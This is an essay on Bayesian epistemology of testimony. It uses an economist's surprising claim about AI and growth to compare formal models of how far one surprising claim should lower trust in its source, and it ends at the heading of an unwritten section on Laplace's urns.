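# How one surprising judgment should change trust in an expert's other claims

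## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In philosophy, testimony is anything one person tells another as true, whether in conversation or in a journal. Non-specialists get most of their beliefs about economics or artificial intelligence (AI) from testimony. Anyone who relies on it needs an estimate of how far to believe each source and a way to revise that estimate when a source says something that sounds wrong.

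An economist with a good record of forecasting inflation now says that AI will have no measurable effect on economic growth by 2035. A listener who has followed the economist for years rates their trust in the economist at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before hearing the claim, the listener would have given it a 10 percent probability.

Ten percent is a defensible figure for late 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5 percent, against the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) argues against the most excited predictions but still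 calls growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even the "modest" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has AI adding to growth by 2030, though by less than half a percentage point.

But the economist's view is close to the sceptical estimates in the literature that Karger and colleagues review. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Arnon projects a total gain in output of 1.5 percent by 2035, or roughly 0.15 points a year. Growth varies by more than that from year to year for many reasons, so someone who accepted Acemoglu's number could say "no measurable effect" and mean it literally. That is a reason to start at 10 percent rather than 1.

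### Three questions in one

After hearing the economist's remark, the listener has to decide what to believe about AI and growth, how much to lower their trust in the economist on AI, and how much to lower it on inflation.

*Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) distinguishes the "credence problem" (how to revise one's degree of belief in a claim) from the "trust problem" (how to revise one's view of the source). In the paper's model, every source answers the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, so the trust problem concerns only the source's reliability on that question. A real economist speaks on many subjects, and we can lose trust in her judgment on one without losing it on the others.

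A surprising claim can lower a listener's trust in the speaker and still move the listener towards believing it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccination causes autism. Anna thinks the claim is false, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. But if she had thought the acquaintance highly reliable, she should also move a little towards the claim. Similarly, the economist's listener may reasonably end up both less sure of the economist and less sure that AI will matter for growth.

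### "Seems wrong" and "was wrong"

A source's reliability on a subject is how strongly what it says depends on what is true, regardless of what anyone thinks of the source. Vallinder and Olsson define it as the probability that the source says a claim is true, given that the claim is true and the source says something about it. For simplicity, they assume that the source is equally likely to deny a false claim when it says something about it. A source with a reliability of 1 is always right, and one with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. A source below 0.5 is anti-reliable, which means its claims are evidence for the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another.

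Trust here means a listener's estimate of a source's reliability, though the everyday word also covers goodwill and keeping promises. The remark about AI may change the listener's trust in the economist without changing how reliable the economist is. Formal models differ on whether a trust of 0.9 means "90 percent sure that this source is reliable" or "I expect this source to be right nine times in ten", and the calculation for updating it depends on which meaning is used.

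A surprising claim is one that the listener thought improbable before hearing it, though it may still be true. A known error is a claim that somebody has checked against the outcome and found false. A claim can be one without being the other. A forecast of mild inflation that everybody believed, but that turned out wrong, is a known error that surprised nobody when the forecaster made it. The economist's claim about AI is surprising, but nobody can check it until the growth figures for 2035 exist.

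Collins and colleagues treat it as obvious that a claim known to be false should affect one's view of the speaker, whether the speaker lied or made a mistake. Some philosophers of testimony go further and endorse lowering trust in a speaker merely because a claim seems implausible to the listener. In the first method, called outcome-based updating, the listener compares past claims with what happened. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test. Enough women have taken one and later learned whether they were pregnant that anyone can work out how often it errs. In the second, called expectation-based updating, the listener revises trust according to how well a claim fits what the listener already believes.

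The second procedure is weaker because it judges the expert by the listener's own opinion. If the 10 percent is badly off, the loss of trust is also a mistake, and it makes the first mistake harder to correct because the listener will now discount the economist's other claims about AI. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested the procedure in simulations, which Merdes and colleagues extended. Simulated agents began with trust of about two-thirds and heard ten reports from one source. When the agents had no background knowledge of the question, those that revised trust by expectation were hardly more accurate in the end than those that kept their trust fixed. They also failed to detect a consistent liar. Their estimates of the source improved when they were told beforehand how often claims of that kind were true, but their accuracy about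 the claims themselves improved only to a limited extent.

So how much the surprise should count depends on the basis for the 10 percent. A listener who has read the growth forecasts can compare the economist's view with them, while one with a vague feeling that AI is a big deal has much less to compare it with.

A known error is also limited evidence about a source. A source who is right nine times in ten is wrong once in ten, so an occasional miss is expected. But unlike a surprising judgment, a known error tells the listener something about the source that doesn't depend on the listener's own views on the subject.

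### How a source can fail

If the economist is wrong about AI, they may not know enough, having last looked closely at AI systems in 2023. Or they may know the facts but reason badly from them, for instance by assuming that an effect too small to see in this year's statistics will still be too small to see in 2035. Or they may make the claim without believing it, because a client likes to hear it.

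The distinction between these three kinds of failure (ignorance, poor reasoning and dishonesty) is old. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume listed what witnesses to a miracle would need before anyone should believe them, including "good-sense, education, and learning" and "undoubted integrity". Good sense guards against bad reasoning, learning against ignorance, and integrity against lies. Hume's critic Thomas Reid wrote in *Judgment* that everyone knows the difference between a lie and an error of judgment.

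Psychologists usually distinguish a source's expertise from its trustworthiness. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) treat expertise as the capacity to give accurate information and trustworthiness as the intention to give it. A carpenter who knows wood may know nothing about neurosurgery, and if he has surplus timber to sell, he may praise a plank that is wrong for the job. A single number for trust combines expertise, which varies by subject, with honesty, which depends partly on motive. A listener who knows only that trust is 0.9 cannot tell which kind of failure the remaining 0.1 allows for. This matters for the question about inflation because not having kept up with AI is no handicap in forecasting prices, but a habit of telling clients what they want to hear might be.

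It is also possible that nothing has failed. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula but reach very different answers because they use different assumptions. Karger and colleagues report 0.07 percentage points a year for the first and 0.5 to 1.3 for the second. Whichever forecast turns out worse, a reader who saw only its headline number and blamed incompetence or bad faith would have misunderstood why the forecasts differ.

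### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its usual form, the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(E | H) means the probability of seeing E if H is true. Writing the same formula for "H is false" and dividing one by the other cancels P(E), and leaves a version that is easier to do in one's head:

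$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The first two fractions are odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

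Suppose a courier brings a parcel to a house one day in five. The dog barks on 80 percent of the days when a parcel comes and on 10 percent of the days when none does. The owner hears barking. The odds of a parcel were 1 to 4 before the barking, and the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the new odds are 8 to 4, a probability of about 67 percent. Silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20/90, and it lowers the probability of a parcel to about 5 percent. If the dog barked equally often with and without a parcel, the ratio would be 1 and the owner should not change the estimate.

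A speaker's report is evidence in the same way as the dog's bark, and the speaker's reliability moves its likelihood ratio away from 1. The dog's owner could count barks and parcels, but a listener often has no such record for a speaker. Merdes and colleagues compare the situation to a classic laboratory task in which people draw chips from an urn to work out whether it is the mostly red urn or the mostly blue one. With testimony, the player isn't told what proportion of the chips in the mostly red urn are red, and has to estimate it from the same draws used to identify the urn.

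The rule also applies to trust. The hypothesis is then "this economist is reliable on AI", and the likelihood ratio compares how often reliable and unreliable economists would make such a claim. It is hard for a listener to estimate that ratio independently of their own view of the claim, because if they think the claim is false, they will also think that reliable economists seldom make it.

### Whether trust must be earned

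Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles a listener to one. As Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony*, most philosophers on both sides accept that people do learn from each other, and Hume himself called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony. Reductionists trace the view to Hume. It is called reductionism because it holds that learning from others reduces to more basic ways of knowing. The hearer perceives that somebody spoke, remembers that such reports have usually been right, and infers that this one is right too.

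Global reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that hardly anybody has checked enough of what they have heard about history or medicine to have such evidence, and that checking what one person says usually means relying on what someone else says. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability, since the same friends may be very reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics. Local reductionists, including Fricker, ask instead for reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Their critics point to small children, who learn from their parents but cannot check what they are told, and to the traveller in an unfamiliar city who seems right to follow a stranger's directions.

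Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may trust a speaker by default, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. Reid's *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) traces this trust to human nature, which includes "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others". Reid argued that the disposition can't come from experience, because it would then grow with experience, and small children are the most trusting people. C. A. J. Coady is among the view's best-known modern defenders. The standing objection is that the view permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by visiting aliens. It appears to be in English and reports that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational.

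Simulations lend modest support to the non-reductionists. In one of the models Merdes and colleagues examined, an agent that starts at 0.5, with no view either way about the source, can never learn from it, because every report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent therefore needs some initial trust in order to learn, but this practical need does not settle whether the trust is justified.

For a local reductionist, the economist's inflation forecasts are the right kind of evidence for trusting the economist on inflation. One odd remark about AI doesn't change that evidence, so trust on inflation should barely change. But if the economist has no checked claims about AI, the listener carried the 0.9 for AI over from inflation, and that needed a justification even before the odd remark.

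A non-reductionist believes the economist by default, on AI as on everything else, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason not to believe a claim. The published growth forecasts could be a defeater for the claim about growth, since they give reasons to think it unlikely. But a defeater for one claim does not automatically defeat the speaker's others. The listener may therefore decline to believe the claim about growth and go on believing the economist's other claims until there is evidence against the economist and not just against that claim.

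The hard case for this view is a listener who has no such forecasts, only a sense that the claim sounds wrong. If that sense is enough to defeat testimony, people will reject whatever surprises them and mostly accept what they already believe. If it is never enough, they face the same problem as in the case of the aliens' notebook.

Some philosophers would disregard the 10 percent entirely if the economist is a real authority on the subject. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces the hearer's own reasons rather than adding to them. Lackey objects that a follower could then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. Lackey instead treats the authority's word as a very strong reason that the hearer adds to the others, which is also how Bayes' rule handles it. Zagzebski's view would help this economist only if the listener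 had grounds to consider an inflation forecaster an authority on AI.

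## How much one surprising claim lowers trust in its source

To apply Bayes' rule to the economist, the listener has to estimate how often reliable and unreliable economists would each deny that AI will measurably affect growth. The listener can take those estimates from either of two well-known models, which differ in how they define an unreliable source. If trust starts at 0.9, the remark lowers it to about 0.64 in one model and about 0.88 in the other.

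### Sources that are either perfect or useless

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed the simpler model for laboratory instruments that may not work, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002), and then applied it to witnesses (Bovens and Hartmann 2003). In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The listener doesn't know which kind of source is speaking. Trust, *r*, is the listener's probability that the source is reliable, and *h* is the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing it.

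For the economist, *r* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1. For *a*, take 0.5, the usual default. Before the economist speaks, there are four possible situations:

| Economist | Claim | Probability of the situation | Chance that the economist then makes the claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Reliable | False | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable | True | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
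| Unreliable | False | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.14, which is how likely the listener should have thought it that the economist would say this. The reliable economist accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14, so the new trust is 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64. The claim is true in 0.095 of the 0.14, so the new belief in the claim is about 0.68. In symbols:

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

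$$h_{\text{new}}=\frac{h\,[r+(1-r)a]}{h\,[r+(1-r)a]+(1-h)(1-r)a}$$

After the remark, the listener thinks the claim is about 68 percent likely, up from 10 percent, but trust in the economist falls from 0.9 to 0.64. Trust here means the probability that the economist never makes a mistake. If the economist is infallible, the claim is certainly true. Otherwise the remark carries no information, and the claim keeps its old probability of 10 percent. The claim's new probability is therefore 0.64 + (0.36 × 0.1), or about 0.68.

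Multiplying *r* by *h* in the table assumes that, before the remark, the economist's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. Bovens and Hartmann consider this plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the source don't depend on the hypothesis. The assumption usually holds, but Merdes and colleagues mention an exception. If the hypothesis is that people have confirmation bias, its truth would make any human witness less reliable. The assumption would also fail if a listener trusted the economist on AI because the economist's favourite theory of growth seemed right, and that theory implied that AI won't matter.

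### When trust falls

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what determines the direction of the change:

$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{1-r_{\text{new}}}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{h}{a}$$

The likelihood ratio is *h*/*a*. A reliable economist denies the effect only if there won't be one, which the listener gives a probability of *h*. An unreliable economist denies it with probability *a*. Unless the listener is already certain about the source (*r* is 0 or 1), trust falls when *h* is smaller than *a*, stays the same when they are equal and rises when *h* is larger. The starting trust affects the size of the change but not its direction. In the example, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1.

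How far trust falls therefore depends on *a* as much as on *h*, and *a* is hard to estimate. An economist who knows nothing about AI would not necessarily deny its effects half the time. If the listener suspects that a client is paying for this opinion, *a* should be close to 1, since a paid advocate would say it regardless. Trust then falls to 0.47 and belief in the claim rises only to 0.53. But suppose that unreliable commentators on AI mostly make excited predictions, and that only one in ten would deny any effect. Then *a* equals *h*, trust stays at 0.9, and belief in the claim rises to 0.91. To judge the economist by this remark, the listener needs some idea of what badly informed or dishonest people tend to say about AI.

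The effect on trust also depends on whether the source states a conclusion or only reports evidence. A doctor may tell a patient "you have the disease" or only "your blood test shows a raised marker". Merdes and colleagues point out that the model needs an extra step for the second kind of report, and the 2002 version includes it. Suppose the economist had said only that no effect of AI shows up in the growth statistics so far. The listener might think this 90 percent likely if AI will have no measurable effect by 2035, and 60 percent likely if it will have one. Since the listener gives "no measurable effect" a probability of 0.10, the overall probability of the report is 0.63. That is above 0.5, so trust rises, to 0.92. Belief that AI will have no measurable effect by 2035 rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. An economist who reports this fact may hold the same opinion about AI as one who draws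 a bold conclusion from it, but only the bold conclusion lowers the listener's trust.

### Reliability as a matter of degree

Most experts are neither infallible nor useless. In the other model, a source may have any reliability between 0 and 1, and the listener's trust is a probability distribution over those values. The model comes from Laputa, a computer program that the philosopher Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere to study how people in a network exchange messages and revise their beliefs. Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) describes the program, and Vallinder and Olsson set out the mathematics.

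Let *x* be the source's reliability, and τ(*x*) the probability density that the listener gives to each value of *x*. The derivation relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a listener certain that the source's reliability is *x* would expect the source to assert a true claim with probability *x* (and, by the symmetry assumption, a false one with probability 1 − *x*). The second is that whether the source speaks at all does not depend on the truth of the claim or on the source's reliability. Vallinder and Olsson call this second assumption innocent, but it is less so for public commentators, some of whom speak up mainly when they have something startling to say.

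Given these assumptions, a source of reliability *x* makes the claim with probability *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*). With *h* at 0.1, that comes to 0.1 for a perfect source, 0.5 for a coin-flipper and 0.9 for a source that is always wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each *x* by this probability and rescales the result. With μ for the mean of the distribution before the claim, the two updates are:

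$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{xh+(1-x)(1-h)}{\mu h+(1-\mu)(1-h)}\;\tau(x)$$

$$h_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mu h}{\mu h+(1-\mu)(1-h)}$$

Only the mean of the distribution affects belief in the claim. With a mean of 0.9, the economist's word has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying the listener's prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives even odds, so belief in the claim rises to 0.50.

The change in trust depends on the whole shape of the distribution. The beta distribution, written beta(α, β), provides a convenient family of shapes. It has a mean of α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows. Each claim that proves true adds 1 to α, and each that proves false adds 1 to β. A listener who considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely starts at beta(1,1). After seeing 17 of the economist's claims proved right and one proved wrong, the listener would reach beta(18,2), which has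 a mean of 0.9.

Nobody has checked the claim about AI, so the listener can't yet add to either side of the tally. But they now think it 50 percent likely to be true, so the claim counts as half a success and half a failure. For any beta distribution, the new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{\alpha+h_{\text{new}}}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

and here it is 18.5/21, or about 0.88. Trust has fallen by two hundredths.

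The formula also separates trust in a remark from trust in the person who made it. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, measures a witness's credibility by the probability that the witness is speaking truly on a particular occasion. Before the economist made the claim, that probability was 0.90. Once the listener hears the claim that AI will have no measurable effect, the economist is speaking truly if and only if the claim is true, so the two probabilities must be equal. Confidence in the remark falls from 0.90 to 0.50, while belief in its content rises from 0.10 to 0.50. McGrew hopes that the updated figure can then be added to the witness's track record, as the beta formula does. A listener may therefore seriously doubt this remark while trusting the economist almost as much as before.

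Trust moves further when the source has a shorter record. If the listener starts from beta(1,1) and sees a single claim proved right, trust becomes beta(2,1), with a mean of 0.67. When this source makes the same 10 percent claim, the listener's belief in it rises only to 0.18. The claim therefore counts as 0.18 of a success, and mean trust falls to 2.18/4, or about 0.55.

Vallinder and Olsson show that in this model, trust falls exactly when the listener thought the claim less than 50 percent likely. This is the earlier condition, that *h* must be smaller than *a*, with *a* fixed at 0.5. It is fixed because symmetry makes a source whose word has no connection with the truth equally likely to assert a claim and to deny it. The listener therefore can't allow for a particular falsehood being popular or unpopular among bad sources, as they can by adjusting *a* in the other model.

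Olsson prints the output of a small demonstration in which Sherlock Holmes and his circle discuss whether a proposition is true. Mrs Hudson gives it a probability of 0.41 when Holmes tells her it is true. Her trust in Holmes falls from 0.634 to 0.628, and her belief in the proposition rises to 0.55. Inspector Lestrade is about 93 percent confident of the proposition, but his own inquiry comes out against it, and his trust in his inquiries falls from 0.500 to 0.355. The beta formula gives the same drop for a source with no record, at beta(1,1), that produces a result considered only 7 percent likely. Lestrade's trust falls further than Mrs Hudson's because he was much more surprised and had no past results by which to judge his methods.

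### If the claim turns out to be false

Suppose that by 2035 the economist's claim about AI's effect on growth is known to be wrong. In the model with only perfect and useless sources, trust drops to zero, however high it was before, because a perfect source can't be wrong. In the model with degrees of reliability, the error adds 1 to β. Beta(18,2) becomes beta(18,3), and mean trust is 18/21, or about 0.86. Beta(2,1), which reflects less evidence, becomes beta(2,2), with a mean of 0.50.

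If the economist proves right, trust ends up higher than it was before the remark. The table gives all the results side by side.

| Model and starting point | Trust before | Trust after the surprising claim | Belief in the claim | Trust if it proves false | Trust if it proves true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect or useless, *a* = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Degrees of reliability, beta(18,2) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
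| Degrees of reliability, beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

(The 0.90 at the end of the second row is a rounded 0.905, so trust does rise slightly.)

In every row, trust after the unchecked claim is an average of the last two columns, weighted by the probability the listener now gives the claim. With beta(18,2), for instance, the listener gives the claim even odds, and 0.88 is halfway between 0.86 and 0.90. This follows from the laws of probability and would hold in any Bayesian model. So a surprising claim can never lower trust in its source more than a proven mistake would, and it should lower trust almost as much only if the listener is still nearly sure the claim is false after hearing the source endorse it.

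Real checks are rarely as conclusive as this assumes. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, note that outcome-based updating treats the outcome as 100 percent reliable, and that one can always ask what justifies that confidence. They accept that the distinction between a claim and its outcome works well enough in practice. But the growth figures for 2035 may not settle the question, since statistical agencies revise them and economists may disagree for years about how much of the growth came from AI. If the listener still thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the economist was right, the same averaging gives a trust of about 0.19 in the model with only perfect and useless sources, and about 0.87 in the model with degrees of reliability under beta(18,2).

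### Why the models disagree, and which suits an expert

Part of the gap is a matter of definition. When *a* is 0.5, a listener who is 90 percent sure that a source is perfect should expect it to be right 95 percent of the time, because a useless source still gets half its yes-or-no answers right. To match an economist who is right nine times in ten, *r* should start at 0.8. The surprising claim then raises belief in it to 0.50 in both models. But the expected share of correct answers falls from 0.90 to 0.72 in the model with only perfect and useless sources, and to 0.88 in the other, so most of the difference in trust remains.

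The drop in trust also depends on the length of the economist's record. Suppose mean trust is still 0.9 but rests on the equivalent of two checked claims instead of twenty, as in beta(1.8, 0.2). The economist's remark then lowers trust to 0.77, and a known error would lower it to 0.60. With the equivalent of two hundred claims, the remark lowers trust only to 0.898. Belief in the claim rises to 0.50 at each of these record lengths. Two listeners can therefore both start with trust of 0.9 and change their belief in the claim about AI by the same amount, yet lose very different amounts of trust in the economist.

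Vallinder and Olsson's model is more widely useful than they suggest. They say that it doesn't take into account the weight of the evidence behind trust, and they recommend it mainly for cases such as strangers meeting online, where nobody has a record yet. But a narrow starting distribution represents a long record quite well, and it gives the result they consider reasonable, that a few mishaps needn't much alter one's trust in an informant who has often proved right.

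The rest of the gap comes from the assumption that a reliable source is never wrong. If every source is either perfect or useless, each claim that proves right doubles the odds that the source is perfect (with *a* at 0.5). A listener who starts at even odds and sees seventeen correct claims in a row reaches odds of more than 130,000 to 1. One mistake then brings trust to zero, and no later success can restore it. The record that led to beta(18,2) was seventeen hits and one miss, so on the strict version of this model the economist had already lost all credibility before saying anything about AI. Changing one's mind would also bring trust to zero, even for an economist who revises a forecast because new data have come in. Merdes and colleagues observe that if a source asserts a claim, then denies it, then asserts it again, the reports are logically inconsistent with the source's being reliable,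 so trust must go to zero when the listener considers them together.

McGrew objects to the model on similar grounds. He argues that it is wrong in virtually every real case to assign a high probability to a witness being perfect, even one with a good record, and that imperfect witnesses almost never speak at random. They may be trying to tell the truth but have poor eyesight or a bad memory. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) likewise point out that even the most diligent and expert people sometimes say things that aren't true. For a human expert with a record, it is clearly better to assume degrees of reliability, and lowering trust from 0.90 to 0.88 after one odd remark is more sensible than lowering it to 0.64.

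The simpler model still fits cases in which the main uncertainty is all-or-nothing, such as whether a thermometer is broken, whether a leaked memo is genuine, or whether an account posting under the economist's name belongs to the economist. Collins and colleagues add that the less one knows about a source, the more appropriate such a minimal model may be. Someone who has no idea how an unreliable stranger would go wrong can treat the stranger's claims as coin flips.

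An expert can raise both kinds of doubt at once. Suppose the listener is 90 percent sure that the economist's usual standard, represented by beta(18,2), applies to this question, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the economist is just guessing. An economist working to the usual standard would make this claim with probability 0.18, and one who is guessing would do so with probability 0.5. Hearing the claim lowers the chance that the usual standard applies from 0.90 to 0.76, and the share of correct answers the listener should expect from 0.86 to 0.79. If the claim proves false, the expected share falls to 0.73. These results lie between those of the two pure models and are probably closer to how a careful person would react to a respected expert who says something strange about a field they don't normally discuss.

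These calculations assume that the listener has a track record relevant to the surprising claim. If the checked claims behind beta(18,2) were all about inflation, beta(2,1) may better describe what the listener knows about the economist's judgment on AI. In that case, trust on AI should start lower and fall further after a surprising claim.

### When a claim is evidence for its opposite

In the model with only perfect and useless sources, the worst source is uninformative, and the listener's belief stays the same. With degrees of reliability, trust (μ) can fall below 0.5. The likelihood ratio of the source's word, μ/(1 − μ), is then less than 1, and the listener treats the source as anti-reliable, taking its claims as evidence for the opposite. In Olsson's demonstration, Holmes's trust in his brother Mycroft is only 0.189. When Mycroft tells him that the proposition is false, Holmes's belief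 that it is true rises from 0.52 to 0.82.

A source that is always wrong on yes-or-no questions is as useful as one that is always right, provided the listener knows it. Collins and colleagues note that if a systematic liar says the road to town goes left, the traveller should turn right. This works best when there are only two roads. If there are five, the liar's answer rules out only one. Similarly, if the economist were always wrong about the size of AI's effect, learning that it won't be zero would still leave open whether it will be tiny or enormous.

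Under the beta(2,1) distribution, the chance that the source's reliability is below 0.5 starts at 25 percent. It rises to 43 percent after the source makes one claim that the listener thought 10 percent likely. A second such claim, on an unrelated question, brings mean trust down to 0.45. Hearing a third then makes the listener believe that claim less, with belief falling from 0.10 to 0.08. All this happens without anyone catching the source in a lie or a mistake, and the calculation would be the same if all three claims were true and the listener's estimates were badly off. Collins and colleagues worry that political camps could polarise quickly if supporters of each party came to treat the other side's evidence as evidence for the contrary.

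Ignorance alone can't make a source anti-reliable, because guessing gives the right answer half the time. The source's claims have to depend on the truth but reverse it. The source may know the truth and want to hide it, or, as Merdes and colleagues suggest, an instrument may have a reversed scale, so that it reads "hot" when the temperature is low. A person might make the equivalent error by misreading a chart the same way every time.

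A long list of wrong answers isn't enough to show that a source is anti-reliable either. Olsson imagines a meteorologist who forecasts rain every day, whatever the weather will be. In a dry month nearly all of these forecasts are wrong, but they aren't evidence of sunshine, because the meteorologist would have made them anyway. Similarly, an economist who dismissed every new technology would have a poor record in a decade of rapid change, but their dismissals would carry no information. In the model with perfect and useless sources, such an economist is a useless source with *a* equal to 1. The model with degrees of reliability can't represent them properly, because it assumes that a source is equally accurate about true and false claims.

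Listeners can learn to reverse what a liar says if they have another way to find out the truth, as the agents in Olsson's larger simulations did. Without one, they risk mistaking honest sources for liars. Merdes and colleagues suggest that if systematic liars are rare, a listener may end up with more accurate beliefs by assuming from the start that no source is wrong more often than right. That seems the better policy towards the economist. A run of odd remarks about AI would be a good reason to stop learning about AI from this economist, but not to believe the reverse of what they say, unless there were some sign that they knew the truth and were hiding it.

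## When an improbable claim leaves trust intact

The economist lost trust by making a claim that the listener thought was only 10 percent likely. But people hear far less probable things every day without trusting the speaker less. When a colleague reads out a new phone number, nobody objects that the odds against that number were millions to one. The dispute over why this is reasonable goes back to Hume's essay on miracles, and the answer affects how much a strange remark should count against an expert.

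### Hume's maxim

Hume argues in *Of Miracles*, a section of the 1748 *Enquiry*, that we believe witnesses only because, in our experience, their reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very unusual, that experience conflicts with our experience of what usually happens. We then believe whichever has the stronger evidence, but less firmly than if nothing opposed it. Hume quotes a Roman saying about a statesman famous for his integrity, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". He defines miracles as violations of the laws of nature and concludes that testimony can establish one only if the testimony's falsehood would be even more miraculous. If someone claimed to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken.

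The maxim gives the right answer in some ordinary cases. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, imagines a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Among a billion people, it would correctly identify 999 of the thousand who have the condition and wrongly identify 999,999 who don't. Only about one positive result in a thousand is right, so a patient who tests positive should still think they are very unlikely to have the condition.

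### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a Welsh minister, prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) presents Price's *Four Dissertations* (1767) as the work in which he used this mathematics against Hume.

Price's reply to Hume, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), includes the example of a newspaper that is right two times in three. It mostly prints uncommon news, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or lightning killing a man. Each of these events is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper, so by Hume's maxim a reader should reject all the reports, even though two-thirds of them are true. A lottery is a stronger example because the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet even the most ordinary report of it convinces us. Price concluded that improbability in itself does not make a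 witness less able to report the truth, since testimony is false only when witnesses deceive or are deceived.

The newspaper argument works because Price counted how often the newspaper was right about uncommon stories, so its record already reflects their rarity. An economist whose past forecasts had mostly sounded unlikely, and had mostly come true, would likewise deserve continued trust after making another unlikely forecast. A record of safe predictions would be a much weaker reason for that trust.

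To apply the trust formula to the lottery, suppose there are 10,000 tickets, one of which wins, and a witness to the draw says it was ticket 4,271. The listener's trust in the witness is 0.9. Before the report, the probability that this ticket had won, *h*, was 0.0001. A witness who hadn't looked would name a number at random, so the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim, *a*, is also 0.0001. The ratio *h*/*a* is 1, so trust stays at 0.9, while belief that ticket 4,271 won rises from 0.0001 to 0.9.

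This also holds for witnesses who are only partly reliable. A witness who is right with probability *x*, and otherwise names a losing ticket at random, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming ticket 4,271 whatever the value of *x*, so the report gives no reason to change our estimate of *x*. But Vallinder and Olsson's model, which is built for yes-or-no questions, lowers trust from a starting point of beta(18,2) to 0.86 and raises belief in the claim only to 0.0009. It assumes that a source who is right nine times in ten will assert any given falsehood one time in ten, which in a lottery would mean announcing about a thousand losing tickets after every draw.

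Now suppose the witness makes the same claim, exactly as improbable as before, but has a motive to name ticket 4,271, perhaps because of a bet. If unreliable, the witness would name that ticket half the time. With *a* at 0.5, the odds that the witness is reliable fall from 9 to 0.0018. Trust in the witness and belief that the ticket won both end up at about 0.002.

Price saw this too. People who have bet on a number will hardly believe someone who knows of the bet and reports that the number came up, but they would believe a stranger who knew nothing about it. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu notes that at most one person in a million has his name, yet people who hear him introduce himself would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is his name. One reader replied that they would be suspicious if he had said "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Both names are rare,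 but a joker or a liar is much more likely to pick the famous one.

### Laplace's two urns

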